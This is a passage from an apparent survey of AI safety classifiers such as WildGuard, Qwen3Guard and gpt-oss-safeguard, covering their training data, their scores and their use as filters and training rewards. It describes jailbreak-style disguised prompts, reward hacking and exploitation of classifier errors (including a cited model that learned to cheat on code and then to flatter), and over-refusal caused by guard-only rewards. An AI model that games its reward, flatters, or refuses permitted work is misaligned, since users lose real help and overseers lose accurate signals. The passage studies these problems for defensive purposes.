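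The longer list also counts some useful answers as harmful. Its sixth category forbids "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", whether or not the advice is correct. A chatbot could break this rule by explaining how to take a neighbour to court over a barking dog, and could avoid breaking it by refusing to answer. A developer whose chatbot gives legal advice would need to delete or rewrite the category.

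### What a harm label leaves out

Llama Guard, too, gives a nearly perfect score to a chat model that refuses everything, because a bare refusal always counts as safe in all but one of the categories in its first list of harm categories. The exception applies when a user expresses an intent to commit suicide or self-harm. Any answer without links to health resources then counts as unsafe, even a supportive one.

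*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a program. A harm classifier should label both the correct command and a refusal to give instructions for violence as "safe", so the label doesn't show whether the chatbot answered the question.

Researchers had sometimes inferred refusals from harm labels, treating every harmful answer as compliance and every safe answer as a refusal. This rule is reasonable when all the prompts are harmful, since a chat model that complies will usually write something harmful. It fails badly on harmless prompts because it counts good, safe answers as refusals.

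Even a perfect harm classifier would detect refusals poorly under this rule. The WildGuard test set has 597 refusals and 1,180 answers that comply, and about 299 of the answers are harmful. If no refusal is harmful, a perfect classifier would mark 299 answers as compliance and the other 1,478 as refusals. It would find all 597 refusals, but with a precision of 40%, which gives an F1 of about 58%. Llama Guard 2 got an F1 of 53.8%, and calling every answer a refusal would give 50.3%.

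A classifier that is worse at detecting harm can be better at detecting refusals. One that Rao and colleagues tested had an F1 of only 45.7% for harmful answers but 73.1% for refusals. It probably flagged many harmless answers just because they complied with the request.

### WildGuard's three labels

WildGuard is a version of Mistral 7B, a language model from the French company Mistral, that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal and whether the answer is harmful. One of its training examples pairs the prompt "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?" with an answer that declines because the user may want to get at protected information. The correct labels mark the answer as a refusal and neither the prompt nor the answer as harmful. Llama Guard labels only harm, so it would not flag this exchange.

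WildGuard's definition of harm is fixed in training and covers 13 kinds in four groups (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses). Developers can't give it their own list, and its output doesn't include the kind of harm.

### How the training data mix ordinary and disguised prompts

The training set has 86,759 examples, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with an answer. Most of the prompts are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests on specific topics, along with harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how best to "fire away" with questions in a debate.

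Rao and colleagues then made disguised versions of the prompts. They collected tactics that real users had tried on chatbots, drew two to seven at random for each prompt, and had a language model rewrite the prompt with them. They disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If only harmful prompts were disguised, a classifier could learn to treat elaborate role-play or a long preamble as a sign of harm, and would then block harmless requests, such as a novelist's.

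| Synthetic prompts | With answers | Without answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmful | 6,062 | 10,451 |
| Ordinary, harmless | 2,931 | 3,086 |
| Disguised, harmful | 4,489 | 11,289 |
| Disguised, harmless | 4,339 | 11,411 |

Each prompt in the first column appears twice, once with a refusal and once with an answer that complies, so the classifier can't predict from the prompt alone whether the answer is a refusal. To get both answers, the researchers added an instruction to comply or to refuse and sent the prompt to several chat models.

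An early version of WildGuard often mistook answers with warnings for refusals, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more than 2,000 difficult answers. These included some that warn the user before helping and others that do most of what the user asked but decline one part.

The rest of the data consists of 9,491 prompts that people had written for earlier datasets and 1,888 from real conversations with chatbots. The real prompts are only 2% of the total, but removing them lowered WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. The labels for the real prompts came from OpenAI's moderation service, which had an F1 of only 12.1% on the harmful prompts in WildGuard's own test set. Some of the 944 real prompts labeled harmless may well be harmful.

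### How the researchers checked the labels

GPT-4 labelled the synthetic answers, and the researchers moved any that didn't match the intended label. They then had people label 500 of the examples. GPT-4's labels matched the annotators' majority vote 92% of the time for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful answers.

Three people labelled each of the about 1,700 exchanges in the test set, and the majority decided the label. They agreed most on refusals, with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers, so it is evidently easier to judge whether an answer is a refusal than whether it is harmful.

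The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the test set and re-examined only the items where it disagreed with the human label, so any corrections would move the labels closer to GPT-4's judgement. This may have slightly raised the scores of GPT-4 and of WildGuard, which had been trained on GPT-4's labels.

### Results on the three tasks

The table shows F1 in per cent:

| Task and test set | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
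|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, WildGuard's test | 70.9 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Disguised prompts only | 46.1 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| Harmful prompts, five public tests | 77.0 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Harmful answers, WildGuard's test | 66.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Harmful answers, four public tests | 73.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Refusals, WildGuard's test | 53.8 | 92.4 | 88.6 |

WildGuard performed about as well as GPT-4, a far larger model available only through OpenAI. WildGuard was slightly better at judging prompts and slightly worse at detecting refusals. The gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 was largest on disguised prompts and refusals. Llama Guard 2 was not trained to detect refusals, so its refusal score comes from the rule that treats safe answers as refusals.

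For refusals, it is fairer to compare WildGuard with an earlier classifier built to detect them, which scored 70.1%. Rao and colleagues report WildGuard's lead over it as 26.4%, but this is a relative improvement, equal to 18.5 percentage points. The earlier classifier scored only 3.8 points higher than a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which got 66.3%.

The training data seem to matter more than the base model. After training on WildGuard's data, Llama 2 7B, the base of the first Llama Guard, had an average F1 on the public tests of 86.0% for prompts and 79.1% for answers, compared with 74.4% and 62.4% for the first Llama Guard. The public tests are better evidence of this than WildGuard's own test set, which the researchers built in the same way as the training data.

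Compared with separate models for each task, the model trained on all three tasks was 6 points better at spotting harmful answers on the public tests, and the other scores changed by less than 2 points. A developer who wants harm and refusal scores can therefore get both from one classifier.

WildGuard performs less well when recognising harm requires expert knowledge. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on financial, medical and legal texts. It outperformed WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and up to 15.3% on answers from those fields.

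### WildGuard as a filter around a chat model

Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard in an application by using it to filter Tulu 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. If WildGuard found harm in a prompt or its answer, the user got a refusal instead. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all disguised. GPT-4 judged whether each final answer complied or refused.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
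|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 32.7% | 3.6% |

With WildGuard, the number of harmful prompts answered fell from about 1,600 to 48, and only one of the 250 harmless prompts was refused. Nvidia made Aegis-Guard by further training the first Llama Guard. Its strict version stopped more attacks than the permissive one but also refused 40 harmless prompts.

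WildGuard might do worse elsewhere, because the disguised prompts came from the same method as its training data, and other kinds of tactics could get past it more often. One refusal out of 250 is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 2%. The first column isn't quite a count of harmful answers, because GPT-4 judged whether the chat model complied, not whether the answer was harmful. A model that tries to help with a crime but gives useless advice still counts as having answered.

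If 5,000 of 1,000,000 prompts were harmful and the rates were the same, the filter would stop about 3,900 harmful requests and refuse about 4,000 harmless ones. If it refused 2% of harmless prompts, it would refuse about 20,000. But ordinary harmless prompts aren't disguised, so they should cause fewer false alarms than the harmless prompts in the test.

The researchers also tested a version of Tulu 2 that had been safety-trained on similar prompts. Without a filter, it answered 2.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones, which is close to what WildGuard achieved on the version without safety training. Adding WildGuard to the safety-trained version lowered the share of harmful prompts answered to 0.7% but raised the share of harmless prompts refused to 1.7%.

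Most of these filters check both the prompt and the answer, and the published rates don't show which check causes the refusals. But according to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, checking prompts reduced harmful output more than checking answers did in some internal tests, and also raised the refusal rate more.

### Refusal as a stand-in for helpfulness

With labels for prompts and for refusals, a developer can sort every exchange into one of four cells:

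| | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | the chat model declines, as it should | the answer may help someone do harm |
| Benign prompt | over-refusal | the user gets an answer |

A chat model that refuses everything looks perfect in the first row but useless in the second. Adding a refusal label is a real improvement over using a harm label alone, and it captures nearly all the helpfulness lost to a filter. Apart from adding delay, a filter can reduce helpfulness only by replacing answers with refusals, because it passes all other answers unchanged.

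Training is different because it changes the answers themselves. A chat model may stop refusing and become vague instead. The instructions for WildGuard's annotators count an answer as compliance if it does a poor job but shows no sign of declining. Under these instructions, the labels for the question about the neighbour's barking dog would be:

| Answer | Helpful | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
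| "Keep a log for a week, show it to your neighbour, and take it to the council if nothing changes." | yes | no | no |
| "There are many ways to deal with noise, and the best one depends on your situation." | no | no | no |
| "Just wait. Every dog stops barking after a week." | no | no | no |
| "I can't help with that." | no | yes | no |

The first three answers get the same labels, although only one is useful. Annotators might call the third harmful, since the definition of harm includes false information, but a classifier would need to know enough about dogs to do the same. The nonsensical answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's data would mostly be labeled as compliance too.

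The refusal label is also misleading in the other direction. If a user asks for five things and the chat model does four of them well but declines the fifth, the answer counts as a refusal. An answer that declines a dangerous request and suggests a safe alternative gets the same label as a bare "no", although Bai and colleagues hoped for this behaviour when they wrote of a "hostage negotiator".

The four cells also depend on the label for the prompt. Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and a chat model refuses 490 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so its over-refusal rate is 2%. If the classifier mislabels 50 of the harmful prompts as harmless, and the chat model correctly refused 49 of those, the measured over-refusal rate is 59 out of 550, or about 11%. On a test set, human labels for the prompts are therefore safer, with the classifier used only to label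 refusals, which it does well. In ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, the same error rate would barely change the result.

A rise in refusals of harmless prompts is therefore good evidence that a chat model has become less helpful, but a low refusal rate is weak evidence that it is helpful. This limitation matters more when the refusal label is part of a training reward. If a developer rewards a chat model for answers that are neither harmful nor refusals, the vague reply about the barking dog gets the same reward as the advice to keep a log, and it is easier to write.

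## Qwen3Guard, a released classifier used as a training reward

In 2025, Qwen, the Alibaba group that builds the Qwen language models, trained a chat model on a reward that combines a harm label, a refusal label and a separate helpfulness score. The two labels come from Qwen3Guard, a family of moderation classifiers that Qwen released under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the classifiers come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and support 119 languages and dialects.

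The main version of the classifier writes three lines for each answer. In Qwen's example, a user asks how to make a bomb and a chat model politely declines. The classifier outputs "Safe", then "None" for the harm category, then "Yes" for refusal. On WildGuard's test set, the version with 4 billion parameters detected refusals with an F1 of 90.2%, slightly above WildGuard's 88.6%.

Qwen trained the classifiers on about 1.19 million examples, 59% of them answers and 41% prompts. Chinese accounts for 27% of the data and English for 22%. Qwen translated the original texts into only 15 more languages, so for most of the 119 languages the classifiers apparently rely on the earlier training of the underlying Qwen3 models.

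Some of the synthetic prompts come in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Chat models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so Qwen got these from language models without such training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. On a small validation set, the labels they chose had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

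### A third label for borderline cases

Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's rules. The data contained few examples of such content, so the researchers assigned this label where classifiers disagreed.

The researchers split the data in half and trained two classifiers on the first half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones. Both classifiers labelled the second half, and the researchers marked every text on which they disagreed as "controversial". They repeated this with the halves swapped, so that no classifier labelled texts it had trained on. They then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the remaining errors.

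The mix of examples matters because it changes how common the classifier expects harm to be. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts gives some text a probability $p$ of being unsafe. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so the classifier calls the text unsafe only if $p$ is above 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples lowers that threshold to 1/3. Texts with $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3 get different labels from the two classifiers and become controversial. (Qwen chose its actual ratios by testing on the validation set and does not report them.)

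The label therefore shows that classifiers were unsure about a text. This may be because reasonable people would apply different rules to it or because it is hard to judge.

Qwen's description is inconsistent about which mix of examples gives the stricter classifier. Qwen first states that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive, which agrees with the calculation, but then assigns the extra safe examples to the strict classifier. The "controversial" labels would be the same either way, because they depend only on whether the two classifiers disagree.

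An application in strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and one in loose mode treats them as safe. The table shows the F1 of the largest classifier on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Nvidia's) | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| OpenAI's | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |

Aegis has strict labels and the other two have lenient ones, so no single mode does well on all three. Qwen also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label. It scored 86.1% on Aegis and 70.2% on OpenAI's set, while the version of the same size with the third label scored 90.9% and 80.2% using the better mode for each.

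Qwen's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each test set. On seven sets of English prompts, this gives the largest classifier an average F1 of 90.0%. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an earlier multilingual classifier. On English answers, Qwen3Guard leads even with strict mode alone, averaging 83.6% against 79.9% for WildGuard, the best of the earlier classifiers.

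### Scoring an answer while the chat model writes it

Qwen3Guard-Gen, the main version, reads a finished prompt or exchange. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as the chat model produces it, so an application can show the answer while it is being generated and stop it partway through. Qwen built the Stream version by adding two small output layers to a Qwen3 model, one that scores the prompt at its last token and one that scores every token of the answer. In Qwen's tests, an answer counts as flagged only after two flagged tokens in a row, so a single wrongly flagged token is not enough to flag it.

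Training this version requires knowing where an answer becomes harmful, and people rarely agree on the exact token. Qwen had several language models continue each harmful answer from every token in it. A token became a candidate if Qwen3Guard-Gen rejected at least 85% of the continuations from it. A larger Qwen model then judged whether the text up to that token was unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marks the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same label as that token.

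The second test is needed because a harmless opening can lead almost inevitably to harm. In the answer "Put a sleeping pill in a sausage and throw it over the fence", the words "Put a sleeping pill" don't yet tell the user to drug the dog, but most continuations may be harmful, given the question about the neighbour's dog.

Scoring incomplete answers costs some accuracy. The table gives the average F1 on English test sets, again with the better mode for each set:

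| Parameters | Prompts, Gen | Prompts, Stream | Answers, Gen | Answers, Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 88.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| 4 billion | 89.3% | 89.1% | 83.7% | 81.8% |
| 8 billion | 90.0% | 88.3% | 83.9% | 81.1% |

The loss on answers is two to three percentage points, but the smallest classifier lost about ten points on a multilingual set of prompts.

To measure the delay, Qwen had people mark the first sentence that was unsafe or controversial in each of 813 answers. In nearly 86% of them, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in that sentence. Detection was slower when the chat model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In those cases, the classifier found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

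An application could also run Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly as the answer is generated. Qwen simulated this with a check every 32 tokens, each of which processes the whole answer so far. For a 512-token answer, the 16 checks process 4,352 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes 512. For a 1,024-token answer, the totals are 16,896 and 1,024, so the saving grows with the length of the answer. Qwen's measurements also show a larger saving for longer answers, but Qwen reports only relative times, so the number of seconds saved is unknown.

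### Two rewards for the same chat model

Qwen recommends using Qwen3Guard-Gen to supply rewards in training. Its researchers tried this on Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first, in what Qwen calls thinking mode. They took harmful prompts, both ordinary and disguised, from the public dataset WildJailbreak and had the model write eight answers to each.

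The training set included only prompts that had drawn both safe and unsafe answers. The training method compares answers to the same prompt, so a prompt whose eight answers all receive the same reward provides no training signal. This filtering left about 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

The guard-only reward depends entirely on Qwen3Guard's safety label. For a prompt with reasoning $t$ and answer $y$, it is

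$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ and } y \text{ both get the label "safe"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $h$ from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the prompt is "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" The helpfulness scores in this table are invented.

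| Answer | $h$ | Guard-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hide the poison in some meat." | 2 | 0 | −10 |
| "I can't help with that." | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| "If the barking is the trouble, keep a log and take it to the council." | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The guard-only reward gives the refusal and the advice the same score, so training tends towards refusals, which are easier to write. The hybrid reward ranks the three answers sensibly, and its helpfulness score also separates useful answers from vague ones. Like the rule for Llama 2-Chat, it applies one case to each answer and has no weight that changes during training, such as the multiplier in Safe RLHF.

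But the hybrid reward penalises refusals, even though all the training prompts are harmful. An answer that says "Don't, it's cruel and illegal" and then suggests contacting the council might count as a refusal and get −5, although many people would think it the best reply.

The penalties also determine how likely an answer can be to fail the classifier before a refusal earns more reward on average. Suppose an attempt at a useful answer scores 3 if it passes and −10 if it fails, and $q$ is the probability that it fails. Its average reward is $3 - 13q$, which is higher than the −5 for a refusal whenever $q$ is below 8/13, or about 62%. Training would therefore favour an attempt over a refusal even if the classifier rejected such attempts 60% of the time. If the penalty for harm were −20, the limit would fall to about 35%.

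Answers labeled "controversial" may have been a further source of risk. They earn nothing under the guard-only reward, which requires the label "safe". The hybrid reward checks for the label "unsafe" instead, so a controversial answer may have received its full helpfulness score. Qwen does not explain how it handled these answers.

### What each reward produced

The researchers tested the chat models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, also from WildJailbreak. They measured safety with WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen chat model, and used WildGuard to count refusals as well. Arena-Hard tests general helpfulness, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming and GPQA tests scientific knowledge. All figures are percentages.

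| Chat model | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct answers, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct answers, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
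| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the chat model became almost perfectly safe in this test by refusing nearly everything. The hybrid reward raised safety from about 60% to over 97%, as measured by WildGuard, and the model refused less often and won more often on Arena-Hard than before training. Qwen published the hybrid version on Hugging Face as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

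A published example shows how a chat model can be safe without refusing. The prompt asks how someone might stage a grandmother's fall down the stairs, supposedly for a thriller. Qwen3-4B described a rigged staircase and a cover-up. After training with the hybrid reward, it gave advice on motive, false clues and consequences, but left out the method.

The mathematics and coding scores changed little. The largest drop was on GPQA in thinking mode, from 55.9% to 51.2% with the hybrid reward. Qwen gives no margins of error, so some of this drop may be chance, but the hybrid version also lost about two points on AIME and one on LiveCodeBench in the same mode.

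Qwen doesn't specify which prompts the refusal rates cover. They probably cover more than the 210 harmless ones, because rates such as 5.3% and 6.5% don't correspond to any whole number of refusals out of 210. If they cover all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only version refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts when answering directly, because at most 2,000 of its roughly 2,135 refusals could have been on harmful prompts. On the same assumption, the hybrid version's 5.3% is about 117 refusals, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been on harmless prompts, so the low rate doesn't establish that the hybrid version avoids over-refusal.

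Arena-Hard is better evidence on this point, because a chat model that often refused ordinary requests would score lower on it. Even the guard-only version dropped only one or two points, so it seems to refuse mainly prompts that resemble its training data.

Qwen also tried Qwen3Guard-Stream as a filter on Qwen3-4B without the reward training, using CARE, a method that rewrites an answer when the classifier flags it. For direct answers, the filter raised safety to 85.7% as judged by Qwen3-235B, about as much as training with the hybrid reward, and made users wait an average of 70 extra tokens. In thinking mode, the filter reached only 72.0%, well below the 83.4% from training.

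### Whether the chat model learned the classifier's mistakes

Qwen3-4B may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes, as Anthropic's chat models apparently did with their reward model. Most research on this problem concerns reward models. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that training a chat model to score higher on a learned reward model eventually lowers its score on a "gold" reward model, which stands for the true goal. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and another to use the reward model's internal activity to detect answers that exploited them. After the first model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also flattered users more, although nothing had rewarded it for that.

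Qwen's researchers knew of the risk and avoided using Qwen3Guard to judge safety in the final test. This rules out the simplest failure, in which the chat model exploits a quirk unique to Qwen3Guard. The test is much less able to detect whether the chat model exploits mistakes that the judges have in common.

Several such mistakes are plausible. Qwen models labelled Qwen3Guard's training data, and a Qwen model is one of the two judges. WildGuard comes from another developer, but it was also trained largely on synthetic prompts and a language model's labels. WildJailbreak supplied both the training and the test prompts, so a chat model that had learned to handle only its style of attack would still do well on the test. Its mix of ordinary and disguised prompts also resembles WildGuard's training data, so the two may overlap.

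WildGuard also flagged fewer answers as unsafe than Qwen3-235B did, and the relative gap widened after training. Before training, Qwen3-235B classified 52.5% of the direct answers as unsafe and WildGuard 35.3%, about two thirds as many. After training with the hybrid reward, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%, so WildGuard flagged about one seventh as many. The relative gap also widened in thinking mode.

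This would be expected if training removed the harmful answers that moderation classifiers detect and left those they miss. But the remaining answers could also be borderline cases that Qwen3-235B judges too strictly. The CARE filter, which didn't train the chat model, had a similar but smaller effect (14.3% and 4.3%), so part of the change probably comes from using any moderation classifier to select answers.

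People could settle this by reading a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree, but Qwen reports no human ratings of the trained chat model's answers. Dai and colleagues had people label their Beaver models' answers, so the safety gain from Safe RLHF has stronger support. Qwen's evidence is somewhat better for helpfulness than for safety, because the Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4.1, was a different model from WorldPM, which supplied the reward.

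### Later training with moderation classifiers

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3 chat models that can look up safety rules before answering. Unlike the Qwen team, they included harmless prompts that look dangerous. A safe answer to a harmful prompt gets a reward of 1.5, even if it is a refusal. A safe answer to a harmless prompt gets 0.5, plus 1.0 if it does what the user asked. This removes the pressure to avoid correct refusals, but the developer has to know in advance which prompts are harmful.

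The chat models first learned to imitate examples, then trained on the reward. These are the results for the smallest, with 4 billion parameters:

| Stage | Safe answers | Wrong refusals on OR-Bench | Wrong refusals on four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.7% | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| After imitation | 96.0% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| After training on the reward | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that wrong refusals averaged 6.0% over all five sets, both before and after training. The rate fell on OR-Bench, which also supplied the harmless training prompts, but more than doubled on the other four sets. The two larger chat models show the same pattern, with smaller increases. Qwen3Guard supplied both the rewards and these safety and refusal judgements, so we can't tell from the table whether the chat models exploited its mistakes.

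*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward much like Qwen's guard-only one on agents, which are chat models that use tools such as web search. The agent got a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard judged its behaviour safe and −1 if not. On four existing safety benchmarks, the average risk score of Qwen3-8B fell from 52.7% to 26.0%, while its accuracy at using tools fell from 83.7% to 79.2%. Because these benchmarks have their own scoring, the result is better evidence that training with Qwen3Guard's reward reduces harm in general than Qwen3Guard's own scores would be.

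Training with the same reward broke another chat model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which began repeating itself or stopped calling tools. Its accuracy fell from 68.4% to zero. Loye and colleagues repeated the training twice with different random seeds, and it failed both times. The model's risk score still improved, from 37.1% to 20.7%, because an agent that takes no action causes little harm. A simple rule-based reward also broke the model, so the fault isn't specific to Qwen3Guard. Loye and colleagues' own reward, which scores tool choice, tool inputs, the final answer and helpfulness separately, kept GLM-4.7-Flash working and cut the average risk of Qwen3-8B to 15.9%.

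Other researchers have changed the form of the reward. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) has GPT-4o reward refusals of harmful prompts and penalise refusals of harmless ones. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. In that paper, the gains often came from more helpful answers, while safety stayed about the same or fell slightly.

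*ThinkSafe* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no reward with the probability that a moderation classifier gives to "safe" over "unsafe", the same kind of score as in *ShieldGemma*. Training can then reward partial improvements, but the probabilities may be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen on records of agents' actions and other new formats. On one test of such records, F1 rose by 56.6 percentage points, so the original classifier can't have scored above 43.4%. Across three tests, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy shrank by 35 points. A chat model trained on the original classifier's scores for such records would have received unreliable rewards, though larger versions may do better.

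A fixed classifier also can't adapt when the chat model learns to exploit the classifier's errors. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) addresses this by training an attacking model, an answering model and a judge together. The judge sorts answers into harmful ones, refusals and good ones. On 3,000 test items, training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 54.9% to 64.3%, and the 14-billion-parameter judge's from 97.0% to 98.2%. The smaller judge was still wrong on more than a third of the items, which leaves many errors for the answering model to exploit.

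## gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, classifiers that read the rules at run time

An application can use Qwen3Guard's third label to be strict or lenient about borderline content, but it can't write its own rules, which some services need. Suppose a user asks how people secretly read someone else's messages, and a chat model replies: "They usually borrow the phone while it's unlocked, install a monitoring app and hide its icon." A cybersecurity tool should allow this answer, because an analyst who checks phones for spyware needs the information. A mental health service should block it if the user has just described being jealous of a partner. A classifier with fixed harm categories labels the answer the same way for both services.

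Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) at the French AI company Mistral use the same two kinds of service to make this argument in *Shieldstral*. They add that public datasets define harm categories in incompatible ways. An answer that correctly explains how to sue a neighbour breaks Llama Guard's rule against specialised legal advice but none of the BeaverTails rules. A classifier trained on both lists would get contradictory labels for that answer.

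Fixed filters also cause problems in practice. A medical physicist called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in his work, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral take the rules as part of their input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. Llama Guard already accepted an edited list of categories, but there is little evidence that it follows the edited version.

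### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss language models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer supplies a written safety policy and a text, which can be a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label. The policy can also cover things other than harm. In OpenAI's examples, a gaming forum looks for posts that discuss cheating, and a review site looks for reviews that seem fake.

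A conventional classifier infers the rules from texts that people labelled under a policy, without access to the policy itself, so new rules require new labels and more training.

The method comes from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding labels that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation.

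OpenAI reduces this cost by running a small classifier first in areas such as biology and self-harm. Safety Reasoner then reads only what the small classifier flags. Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 answers are harmful, and the small classifier catches 98% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It passes on 104,400 answers. If the reasoning model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the results are:

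| Arrangement | Answers the reasoning model reads | Harmful answers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 1,000,000 | 4,500 | 19,900 |
| Small classifier first | 104,400 | 4,410 | 1,990 |

The two-stage arrangement misses 90 harmful answers and cuts the reading by about 90%. The estimated drop in false alarms is probably too large, because a harmless answer wrongly flagged by one classifier is more likely to be wrongly flagged by the other.

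OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user is reading the answer. This removes the wait, but the user may see harmful text before OpenAI can intervene.

OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach when harms are new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, a developer has few labelled examples, or a good explanation matters more than speed. But it has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks.

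### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, the model receives several policies at once, and its answer for a text counts as correct only if it gets the label right for every policy.

| Model | Internal test, all labels right | OpenAI's 2022 test set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
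|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the internal test, even the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for only 46.3% of the texts. The error rate for a single policy is much lower, but OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each text had. If there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten, it would be about 93%.

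The extra training raised scores by 12 to 14 points over plain gpt-oss on the internal test and by about 3 to 4 points on the public ones. Model size mattered much less. The version with 120 billion parameters led the smaller one by 2.7 points on the internal test and had no advantage on the two public ones. OpenAI finds it surprising that both versions beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model, on the internal test, but the smaller version's lead is only 0.4 points.

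### How Shieldstral turns a rule into a score

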